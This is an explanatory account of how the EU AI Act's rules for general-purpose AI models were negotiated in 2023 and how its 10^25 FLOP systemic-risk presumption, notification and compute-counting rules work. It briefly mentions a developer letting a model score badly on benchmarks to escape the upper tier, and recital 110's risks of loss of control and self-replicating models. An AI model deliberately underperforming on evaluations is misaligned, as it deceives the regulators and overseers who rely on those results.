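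European developers also objected to the compute test. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German company Aleph Alpha and two other firms, claimed that compute indicated a model's size but was otherwise uncorrelated with its capabilities. Google's own paper contradicts this. The statement also linked the measure to ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips that developers mainly use for training, which makes its technical argument less credible.

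It proposed instead to divide models by openness. Developers that published their model, its documentation and a guide to responsible use would have few further duties. Those that kept their models closed would need outside testing before release and independent checks afterwards. This would have placed most of the burden on companies such as OpenAI. But developers could limit what they published to protect "business secrets", so a model could count as open even if its developer withheld a good deal. Aleph Alpha itself had done badly in Stanford's June study of disclosure.

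### Three tiers on the table

The first trilogue took place on 14 June, immediately after the Parliament's vote, and the second, in July, settled less controversial matters. The idea of tiers entered the talks at the third, on 2 and 3 October, when the Commission orally suggested "a two-tier compromise solution", according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), which relays a report by the news service Contexte. All foundation models would be subject to good practices such as documentation and testing, and some would face further duties such as outside audits. Open Future, which promotes open-source development, noted that its July policy paper had suggested something similar.

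The Spanish presidency then worked out three tiers, as the European AI Forum described them:

1. All foundation models would have transparency duties, such as documenting the model and its training and reporting the results of internal tests.
2. "Very capable" foundation models, identified by training compute, would also undergo attacks by approved outside testers looking for weaknesses.
3. Widely used general-purpose AI systems would have duties based on their number of registered business or private users.

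Zenner had put compute and reach on one list of evidence. The presidency separated them, with compute to be used to identify powerful models and user numbers to identify popular products.

These were still outlines. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 17 October, the presidency told the member states' ambassadors that it was seeking a "common understanding" on foundation models at the next trilogue. Officials would then draft the wording in time for another meeting on 6 December.

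The day before that trilogue, Dragoș Tudorache said he could not see "any scenario" in which the rules for foundation models disappeared. He told Fleming-Jones, in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, that he expected the negotiators to narrow the definition. The term had come to include smaller models, and the Parliament was looking for "technical criteria" to identify which models the rules should cover. The rules would cover ChatGPT because it was "at the top of the food chain".

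Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported that the negotiators made progress when they met on the evening of 24 October. They leaned towards stricter duties for "high-impact" models but had not defined the term, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). Biden signed his executive order on AI six days later. The order may have made a compute threshold look more respectable in Brussels, but the presidency had already proposed measuring compute.

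### The search for a dividing line

The presidency followed up with draft duties on 5 November. Two days later it proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce certain duties of foundation-model providers, as Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reported. The Commission would be able to demand access to a model, and "high-impact" models would undergo simulated attacks by internal or qualified outside teams.

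Tudorache and his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, sent other MEPs their response on 8 November, for a meeting the next day. They proposed four preliminary criteria for identifying the top tier, with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* (2023). These thresholds would decide which companies had the heaviest duties. In June the Parliament had left the threshold for large training runs to the AI Office, and no duties had depended on it.

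During the trilogue, negotiators considered compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 300 times the lowest threshold and a three-hundredth of the highest. Depending on the threshold chosen, the top tier could therefore include dozens of existing models or none.

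With the shift to tiers, the Parliament gave up the idea that all foundation model developers should have the same duties. The presidency's first tier still covered every foundation model, so Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) goes too far in describing the shift as the Parliament abandoning its plan for rules covering all of them. Developers of most models could now expect to write documentation and run tests themselves, while outside scrutiny would concentrate on a few companies, most of them American.

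The Parliament kept the principle behind Article 28b, that a developer has duties because of the model it makes, regardless of how its customers use it. The presidency's draft went further on enforcement than the Parliament had in June, when MEPs left fines to national authorities. The draft would let the Commission penalise providers and order them to comply.

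## The November 2023 deadlock and the December agreement

The Spanish presidency's draft duties of 5 November lasted less than a week. In the Council's working party on telecommunications, national officials attacked the plan, and some wanted no rules for foundation models at all. France led the opposition, with support from Germany and Italy. The Parliament's negotiators responded by ending a meeting two hours early. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) dates the breakdown to 9 November, but Table.Media and Kai Zenner, who took part in the walkout, date it to Friday, 10 November.

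Table.Media reported that the MEPs left because the presidency had no clear mandate. A presidency negotiates for all the governments, so Parliament can't rely on its offers if the largest governments reject them. The Council also needed a qualified majority to pass the Act, which meant at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more country to block the text.

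Zenner put the chance of the Act passing at "maybe 0% or 10%" as he left the room and at about 50% the following Wednesday, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. The last trilogue of the year was scheduled for 6 December. Kohn and van Neerven expected that a deal would be needed by about February 2024, because the Parliament faced elections in June.

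### The case for regulating uses

Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative on 18 November in a short joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" and that the risks lay in the application.

This approach is appealing because regulators do not have to guess which models are dangerous. If a recruitment tool discriminates against applicants, the high-risk rules apply whether it runs on GPT-4, a small European model or a simple formula. A developer whose customers only draft wedding speeches has nothing to comply with. The governments also accepted rules for general-purpose *systems*, so the Act could have covered ChatGPT as a product but not the model inside it. This was close to the position that all 27 governments had adopted in December 2022,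 and the Parliament had moved further from that position than they had.

They also opposed "un-tested norms", an objection for which supporters of regulation had supplied the best evidence. MEPs had acknowledged in a June recital that methods for auditing foundation models were still being developed, and the Stanford researchers who graded companies against the June text had to create their own scales. A binding duty to evaluate models would have relied on methods that nobody had validated, and correcting a bad rule in an EU law can take years.

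In place of such rules, the governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", based on principles from the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries' talks on AI. Every developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a standard description of the model. It would cover:

- the number of parameters;
- the intended use and the limitations;
- the results of studies on bias;
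- the results of red-teaming.

A new governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report developers that broke the code. Nobody would face a penalty at first, but if developers repeatedly ignored reported breaches during an observation period, the EU could add sanctions after analysing what had gone wrong.

The governments also wanted to protect European developers. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the French start-up Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha feared the rules would slow them down as they tried to catch up with American and Chinese rivals. Aleph Alpha had recently secured a funding commitment of $500 million. Table.Media reported on 17 November that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose the two tiers.

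These companies had reasons to object to tiers, even though tiers were supposed to spare everyone except a few American firms. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the governments worried that customers would trust the smaller European providers less if only the largest providers had binding commitments. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also hoped to build much larger models, and could expect to reach the upper tier if they succeeded.

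The paper's own proposals weakened its argument. The governments wanted their code to secure "the foundation models against abuse" and red-teaming results to appear on every model card. Resistance to abuse is a property of the model, whatever a customer builds with it. The governments had therefore accepted that some of the risk lay in the technology, and the remaining dispute was largely about who would check the models and what would happen to a developer that failed the check.

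### The replies

Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) quoted an unnamed Parliament official as saying, "This is a declaration of war." The shadow rapporteurs cancelled a meeting planned for Monday 20 November. Table.Media reported the next day that the Council had no majority in sight for statutory rules and that the Parliament rejected the alternative.

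In a working document of 24 November, MEPs said they could accept codes of practice, but only as an addition to binding transparency rules for all foundation models, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). They also wanted small companies, civil society and academics to draft the codes.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered the three governments point by point in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It rejected the comparison of a general model to a hammer, which nobody can design to be harmless, because a model's developer chooses the training data and the design, and those choices affect every product later built on the model. FLI also argued that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens.

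FLI pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had simply left the EU's code of practice on disinformation. It also noted that developers already widely used model cards, which Google researchers had introduced in 2019, so requiring them would change little. Developers also fill in the cards themselves, with no outside check.

FLI exaggerated in saying the proposal exempted foundation models "from regulation entirely", since the cards would have been compulsory and sanctions could have followed. But its example of X was a good one, because the governments' plan depended on companies cooperating during a period when they risked nothing by refusing.

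As the talks ended, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) argued on economic grounds that developers should bear the duties. In law and economics, a duty should usually fall on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A developer can correct a fault once for all its customers, who would otherwise each have to correct it themselves. Hacker also cited an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that compliance would add about 1% to the development costs of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, or about €100,000 for a model that cost €10 million to develop. This weakens the claim that the rules would have crippled Mistral, although The Future Society wanted such rules, and any estimate made before the duties were final was partly guesswork.

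### Letters on both sides

On 26 November, AI4People, a forum run by the science and democracy organisation Atomium, published an open letter, *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023). Its members were "shocked" by the three governments' position, which they said served "non-European interests". Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reported that they addressed the letter to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz and warned of companies putting profits before public safety. On 28 November, AI experts wrote separately to the German government, warning that if the EU dropped foundation models from the Act, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, 2023). Another group of scholars, think tanks and civil society organisations backed the Spanish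 presidency's tiers.

Industry associations responded on 27 November with a joint statement published by the lobby group DOT Europe. They objected that the proposed rules for models were unclear in their scope and definitions, and that they departed from technological neutrality.

However, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 smaller companies, wanted the Act to cover foundation models. Its members mostly buy models, so without such rules they would have had to deal with faults in models that other companies had built. The three governments spoke of protecting European companies, but their position protected the few that made models from rules that many more wanted.

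The campaign group Control AI added a YouGov poll of people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Davies reported that more than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models and more than 80% wanted their makers to be liable for damage. The poll is some evidence of public mood, but few respondents can have had a view on whether a law should regulate models or systems.

Most of these arguments were about costs, accountability and fundamental rights, and catastrophic risk was less prominent. In *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations mentioned calls for political leaders to prepare for AI that could "outsmart humans", and objected that the three governments would exempt the most powerful models.

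### The Commission's compromise of 19 November

The Commission circulated its own text a day after the joint paper. It kept the two tiers, but much of the rest followed the three governments' requests. As they had suggested, it distinguished models from general-purpose AI systems. It replaced "foundation model" with **general-purpose AI model**, the term in the final Act. Developers would document their models through model cards and could follow codes of practice to show compliance.

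Models that posed a "systemic risk" would have extra duties, and compute would be the initial test for identifying them. Kohn and van Neerven noted that the text mentioned no sanctions.

The three institutions discussed it on 21 November without agreeing. Another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

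### The presidency's text of 28 November

The presidency then sent the governments a fuller version for their ambassadors to discuss on 1 December. In its cover note, the Council of the European Union said the text contained "only very limited obligations".

The draft placed a model in the upper tier if it had high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that matched or exceeded those of the most advanced models, or if its reach gave it a significant impact on the EU market. It presumed high-impact capabilities above 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and significant market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access. The AI Office could also add a model if it judged the capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

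The two thresholds would have covered very different models. Anderljung and colleagues, who had proposed 10^26 in July as an example, thought that perhaps no developer had yet used that much compute. Ten thousand business customers is not many for a successful online service. The upper tier would therefore probably have consisted at first of popular models, including some of modest ability.

Every provider of a general-purpose model would have had to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, document it, inform downstream providers, respect copyright and mark synthetic content so that software could detect it. Providers of upper-tier models would also have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure their models and help the Commission prepare codes of practice. A provider that followed an approved code would have been presumed to comply,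 while one that chose not to would have had to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

This made the codes much stronger than they were in the three governments' paper. The Commission could demand documents, test a model through remote access and order a company to withdraw it. It could also impose fines, although the presidency left the percentage of turnover blank, marked "[X]".

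The presidency also tried to tighten the old exemption for developers who excluded high-risk uses in their instructions. A footnote suggested that, as well as excluding these uses in its terms of use, a provider of a general-purpose system should use technical means to prevent them, for example by making the system refuse certain requests.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

The final trilogue began on 6 December. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft of that date, presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier threshold.

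The drafters had also removed reach as a separate way into the tier, but in their haste they left an outdated cross-reference. The AI Office could still add models with capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)", but point (b), previously the test for reach, now contained the office's own power to add models. The number of business users remained one of the criteria the office could consider when it designated a model.

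Neither draft explains the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP or identifies who asked for it. The closest public argument came from Bas, the researcher who had wanted a threshold of 10^24 FLOP so that the rules would apply to existing models at once. But his figure was a tenth of that, and nothing connects his paper to the change. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* cites The Future Society's compliance study for the range of thresholds that negotiators considered, but names no delegation.

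The threshold may have been lowered from 10^26 FLOP so that it would cover GPT-4. FLI had cited an estimate that GPT-4 took about 71 times as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which puts GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25. Under a threshold of 10^26, GPT-4 would not have been presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even though it was among the most advanced models on the market and the draft defined such capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The lower threshold removed that contradiction. Once reach no longer counted as a separate test, a threshold of 10^26 might also have left the new tier empty.

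The Commission's later explanation fits this reading. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Act set the threshold at 10^25 to "capture the most advanced models", which cost an estimated tens of millions of euros to train. A TechCrunch report of 7 December, reposted by AIPressRoom, noted that very few existing models appeared to meet the threshold. It was lower than the 10^26 in President Biden's executive order, issued five weeks before the trilogue began.

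### The deal

Negotiators met from 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December until 1 p.m. the next day, and settled the rules for general-purpose AI in that session. The remaining talks, mainly about police use of facial recognition and other biometric technology, ended shortly before midnight on Friday. In total, the discussions lasted more than 37 hours.

Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* placed the outcome on foundation models close to the Commission's compromise. That is a better description than the one in Agence Europe's report on the deal a day later, which said the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". The Parliament won binding duties on developers, backed by fines. The three governments got codes of practice, but as a way to comply with the law and not as a substitute for it. The agreement also included tiers, which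 they had explicitly opposed. Even so, Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who led the talks for the Council, said France and Germany supported the text, as Silicon UK reported.

### The final duties

Article 53 of the final Act applies to all general-purpose AI models. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give downstream providers enough information to understand the model and meet their own obligations. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content.

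Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

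| | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All foundation models equally | All general-purpose models; upper tier presumed above 10^26 FLOP or from 10,000 business users | All general-purpose models; upper tier presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or by Commission decision |
| Evaluation | All models; independent experts as one option | All models, with standardised methods | Upper tier, including adversarial testing; other providers document their results |
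| Risk mitigation | All models; foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, environment and democracy | Upper tier; systemic risks | Upper tier; systemic risks, including those from development |
| Incident reporting | None for a model on its own | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| Cybersecurity | Appropriate level for all models | Upper tier; model and infrastructure | Upper tier; model and infrastructure |
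| Copyright | Generative models: summary of copyrighted training data | All models: compliance policy and summary of all training content | All models: compliance policy and summary of all training content |
| Open source | No exemption | No exemption yet; governments asked whether they would accept one | Exempt from documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk |
| Enforcement | National authorities; up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | Commission; percentage left blank | Commission, through the AI Office; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

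Most developers ended up with far lighter duties than in the June text. They no longer have to evaluate or secure their models under the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, check their training data for bias, run a quality management system or enter each model in a public database. The reference to "predictability, interpretability, corrigibility" was removed for all developers, including the largest companies. The reference to independent experts was also removed, so a provider in the upper tier can do the required testing itself. Energy use remained as an item in the technical documentation.

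Companies in the upper tier gained some duties that were not in MEPs' June text. They have to report incidents even when the model is not part of their own high-risk product. The November draft had mentioned only risks from placing a model on the market or using it, but the Act also requires these companies to mitigate risks from "development", which is closer to what the pause advocates wanted. It still excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before release, so it does not regulate a dangerous model that stays in the laboratory.

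LexBlog notes that the required summary of training data no longer concerns only copyrighted material, so a company does not have to work out which of its data is under copyright. The Parliament also explained, as the June text had not, that the summary should be broad but need not be technical. A company can therefore name its largest collections of data and describe its other sources in prose, without listing every book.

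Drafters also added a numerical guide to what counts as a general-purpose model, which the June text had lacked. A recital in the December draft suggested that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, could be general enough to qualify.

The exemption for open models was one of the last points to take shape. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a Euractiv report that the Act would exempt open models with public parameters from all but a few duties, including the copyright policy and the training summary. TechCrunch's source thought Mistral might still have to comply, because the exemption might lapse once a company sold the model. The governments that had fought for Mistral therefore could not be sure in December how much they had achieved for it.

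The EU's later effort to soften its digital laws has so far left these duties in place. Legislators agreed in May 2026 to delay the high-risk rules, but none of the main changes listed in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026) concerns Article 53 or 55.

### How the definition of systemic risk changed

The 28 November draft defined a systemic risk as one that is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and could seriously harm "products, capital and services and the society as a whole". Its examples included national security and public health, but "products, capital and services" reads like a description of the single market.

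By 6 December the definition required a systemic risk both to have a significant impact on the internal market because of the model's reach and to involve actual or foreseeable harm to people's health, safety or rights, to public security or to society at large. The risk also had to be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products built on it.

The drafters later changed "and" to "or", so under the final Act the significant impact can come from either the model's reach or its negative effects. A model with only a hundred users would have failed the December wording's reach requirement, even if it could help one of them start a pandemic. Under the final wording, its effects could be enough, although the requirement that the risk can spread "across the value chain" still fits this case badly.

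The definition also requires the risk to be *specific* to high-impact capabilities, which may exclude more than the drafters intended. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* applied this condition to the risks that OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, such as disinformation, bias, privacy and weapons. Smaller, earlier models had already shown most of them. The main new risk was that GPT-4, when connected to other systems, could find dangerous alternatives to substances that its safeguards blocked. Read literally, the definition would exclude any danger that weaker models share. A more sensible reading is that such a danger becomes systemic when greater capability makes it much worse, but the text does not state this explicitly.

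### Recital 110

The draft of 6 December also contained a long recital on what systemic risks might be, which became recital 110 of the final Act almost unchanged. It begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to public health, democratic processes and economic security. It then lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified:

- deliberate misuse, and "unintended issues of control" when a model does not act as people intend;
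- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to making weapons;
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems;
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- bias, disinformation and loss of privacy;
- a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city" or an entire field of activity.

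Apart from "corrigibility" and a phrase about delegating control to AI, MEPs had not addressed these dangers in the June text, which did not mention weapons, cyberattacks by AI or self-replicating models. The November draft mentioned "alignment" once, as a training technique that companies should document where applicable. Judging by these drafts, explicit language about catastrophic dangers entered the text between 28 November and 6 December 2023, in the last days before the deal. The presidency had left several recitals for later, so someone may have written the list earlier.

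The phrase "international approaches" points to the list's sources. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1 and 2 November, governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which contains the same words about misuse and control. The items on weapons, cyberattack, infrastructure, self-replication and chain reactions follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, published on 30 October, in nearly the same words and order. France, Germany and Italy had endorsed both documents, and their paper against binding rules had recommended the G7 principles as the basis for a voluntary code. The Act uses the dangers listed in the G7 code to explain a binding duty.

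This is a much closer match than any between the Act and the open letters of 2023. Safety researchers had been describing the same dangers for years, and in July Anderljung and colleagues had written about biological weapons and loss of control. But their concerns reached the Act in wording that governments had already negotiated.

Recitals create no duties of their own, but regulators and courts use them to interpret the articles. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and the list of risks in recital 110 makes it hard for a company in the upper tier to argue that the term covers only bias and disinformation. It would be equally hard to argue that the term excludes such harms, because the list includes those that Gebru and the AI Now Institute had emphasised. The list does not include human extinction, and the largest area it describes a disaster affecting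 is a whole city.

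## How the 10^25 FLOP presumption works and how well it tracks risk

Companies have to address the dangers in recital 110 only if their models are in the systemic-risk tier. The Act defines that tier by a model's capabilities, but the negotiators had no accepted way to measure those when they agreed on the definition. They used training compute as a proxy, and three years later it still largely determines which models are in the tier.

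### Two ways into the upper tier

Article 51 of the AI Act places a model in the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Benchmarks and other technical tools are supposed to show whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can specify these tools in delegated acts, which change technical parts of a law without reopening it. Until it does, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

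The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, approved in July 2025, explain how it applies these rules. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission holds that only compute can currently oblige a company to report a model, either when training passes 10^25 FLOP or when another company heavily modifies a model already in the tier. A highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP might meet the legal definition, but its developer would have no official test to check it against.

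### Notice, sometimes before training starts

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs and reserve chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total compute before the main run begins. A company whose estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP reports the figure to two significant digits and explains how it calculated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep tracking the model's compute, because later training can push the total above it.

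The Parliament's June 2023 text did not require companies to report training runs. Under the final rules, the Commission can learn of a run before it starts, but the company does not need permission to start it.

### What a company can argue

With its notification, a company may argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence itself.

A company's obvious argument against the presumption is that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can support this with benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecasts of those results. The European Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a company has a better chance of succeeding at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than at 10^26.

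A company can also concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it is harmless. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for this argument. Otherwise, a company could avoid having its safeguards checked by saying that it had them. If a model could help someone make a weapon and its developer has trained it to refuse, the model stays in the tier, and the refusals count towards meeting the developer's duties there.

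The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission plans to reject them, it must send the company a draft decision and hear its reply. If it accepts them, the duties end when the company learns of the decision, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission judges whether a model has "high-impact capabilities" by comparing it with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so a new model that would have led the field in 2023 may be unremarkable in 2026. Kai Zenner's 2023 proposal would have let outdated models leave the tier, but under the Act a company makes its case when it notifies the Commission. Article 52 provides no later review for a model that entered the tier on compute and then became outdated.

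### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can put a model in the tier even if its training never reached 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or the cost, time or energy that training took;
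- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results, the ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed from 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

No single item is decisive by law, but the European Commission wrote in its guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". A company can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider.

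The Act relies on designation to address most complaints about the compute threshold, so it matters whether the Commission uses this power. To designate a model, officials must find it, collect evidence about it and write a decision that would withstand a legal challenge, none of which the presumption requires.

### Estimating a model's compute

Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the training compute of a typical language model. The Commission's guidelines give this approximation:

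C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of the model's parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in its training data. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six.

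| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta, 2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 380% |

GPT-3 has 2.5 times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, but Meta's model took twenty times as much compute to train because it was trained on fifty times as many tokens. If Meta had used about 24 trillion tokens, Llama 3 70B would have crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

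The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the total number would overstate their compute.

Companies can also estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. The Commission gives the example of a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. At 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, ten thousand of these chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

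The guidelines allow compute estimates to be wrong by up to 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still have followed them. This margin alone leaves some doubt about whether models near the threshold exceed it.

### What goes into the total

The Act counts cumulative compute, which covers more than the main training run. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later training by the same company. If a developer uses a model to generate private training data, it must count the compute used to generate that data, including any text it discards. A developer that builds on an existing model's parameters must also count the compute used to train them.

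It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose only benefit was what its staff learned, the generation of publicly available data, and the training of separate "reward models", which score a model's answers while it learns. The most important exclusion is the training of a parent model used in **distillation**, a technique in which a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger one.

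### The lower threshold and modified models

Compute also helps determine whether the Act's lighter duties apply. The definition of a general-purpose model includes "significant generality", which a developer cannot easily check. The Commission therefore uses an indicator, which a model meets if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from text.

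The figure is roughly the compute companies use to train a model with a billion parameters, the size mentioned in a recital of the Act. The Commission first proposed a different value, based partly on academic and non-profit research models that it later judged unrepresentative. The Commission's eight final examples used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The one with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute, so parameter count alone would have ranked them poorly by compute.

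GPT-3 passes this test with about three times the required compute. The test allows exceptions. A program that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model could qualify with less than 10^23.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As an indicative threshold, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose the firm that builds the recruitment tool retrains Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens of job applications. By the formula, this takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. The limit is about 1.3 × 10^25, more than five thousand times as much, so the firm has no duties as a model provider. If the firm did pass the limit, its modified model would be in the upper tier, because the original is.

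If a company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, it instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the upper tier. The Commission accepted that few modifications reached the limit in 2025 and described the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

The guidelines close most of the loophole that Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out, in which a company takes an open model just below the threshold and trains it further. A company that added 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training to Llama 3 70B would have to notify the Commission, because the addition would exceed a third of the model's original compute and bring the total above 10^25 FLOP.

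The rules leave a small gap. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute. Neither company would then clearly be the provider of an upper-tier model, though the Commission could decide otherwise because the one-third rule is only an indicator.

A more basic weakness is that the rule measures how much computation goes into training, regardless of what the model is trained on. A short training run on dangerous biology could change a model's risks more than a long one on Dutch legal texts.

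### Why regulators count compute

The strongest reason is still the one that Anderljung and colleagues gave in 2023, that regulators can apply a compute threshold before training begins.

Compute is also easy to express because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, so the law does not need a threshold for each. The wording of a company's marketing or terms of use has little effect on that number, whereas it could affect the "intended purpose" in the 2021 proposal.

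Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. If a low benchmark score kept a model out of the upper tier, a developer would have a reason to let the model do badly. Using less compute usually produces a weaker model, and a developer that wanted to conceal its compute would have to hide chips, electricity use and invoices. Manipulation becomes easier if the counting rules let a company move compute into a category that does not count, such as the training of a parent model.

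Finally, the threshold excludes most developers. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, mentions at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's lower indicator. In a separate count from about the same time, Epoch AI found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from only twelve developers. The heavier duties would therefore apply to roughly one in ten of the models above the lower indicator.

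Compute is convenient to measure, but that doesn't mean it identifies risky models. Recital 111 of the AI Act says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Yet when the Commission explained its lower compute threshold in 2025, it called compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

Many developers do not publish their compute, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each model out of the calculation and then estimating its compute from its scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

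That relationship is close enough to distinguish models whose compute differs by a factor of a thousand, but not to classify models reliably near a legal threshold. From the models' scores, the method estimated that Llama 3 70B was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the real figure, and that Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was trained with 1.5 × 10^25, when the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Both estimates exceeded the Act's 10^25 threshold, although neither model did. Epoch AI designed the exercise to fill gaps in its data, and a handful of models is too few to be conclusive, but the results show how compute and capability can diverge near the threshold.

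### Better algorithms

These two models also illustrate the most common objection to a fixed threshold, which is that better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same compute. Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because algorithms had improved further and the estimate would probably have been too high.

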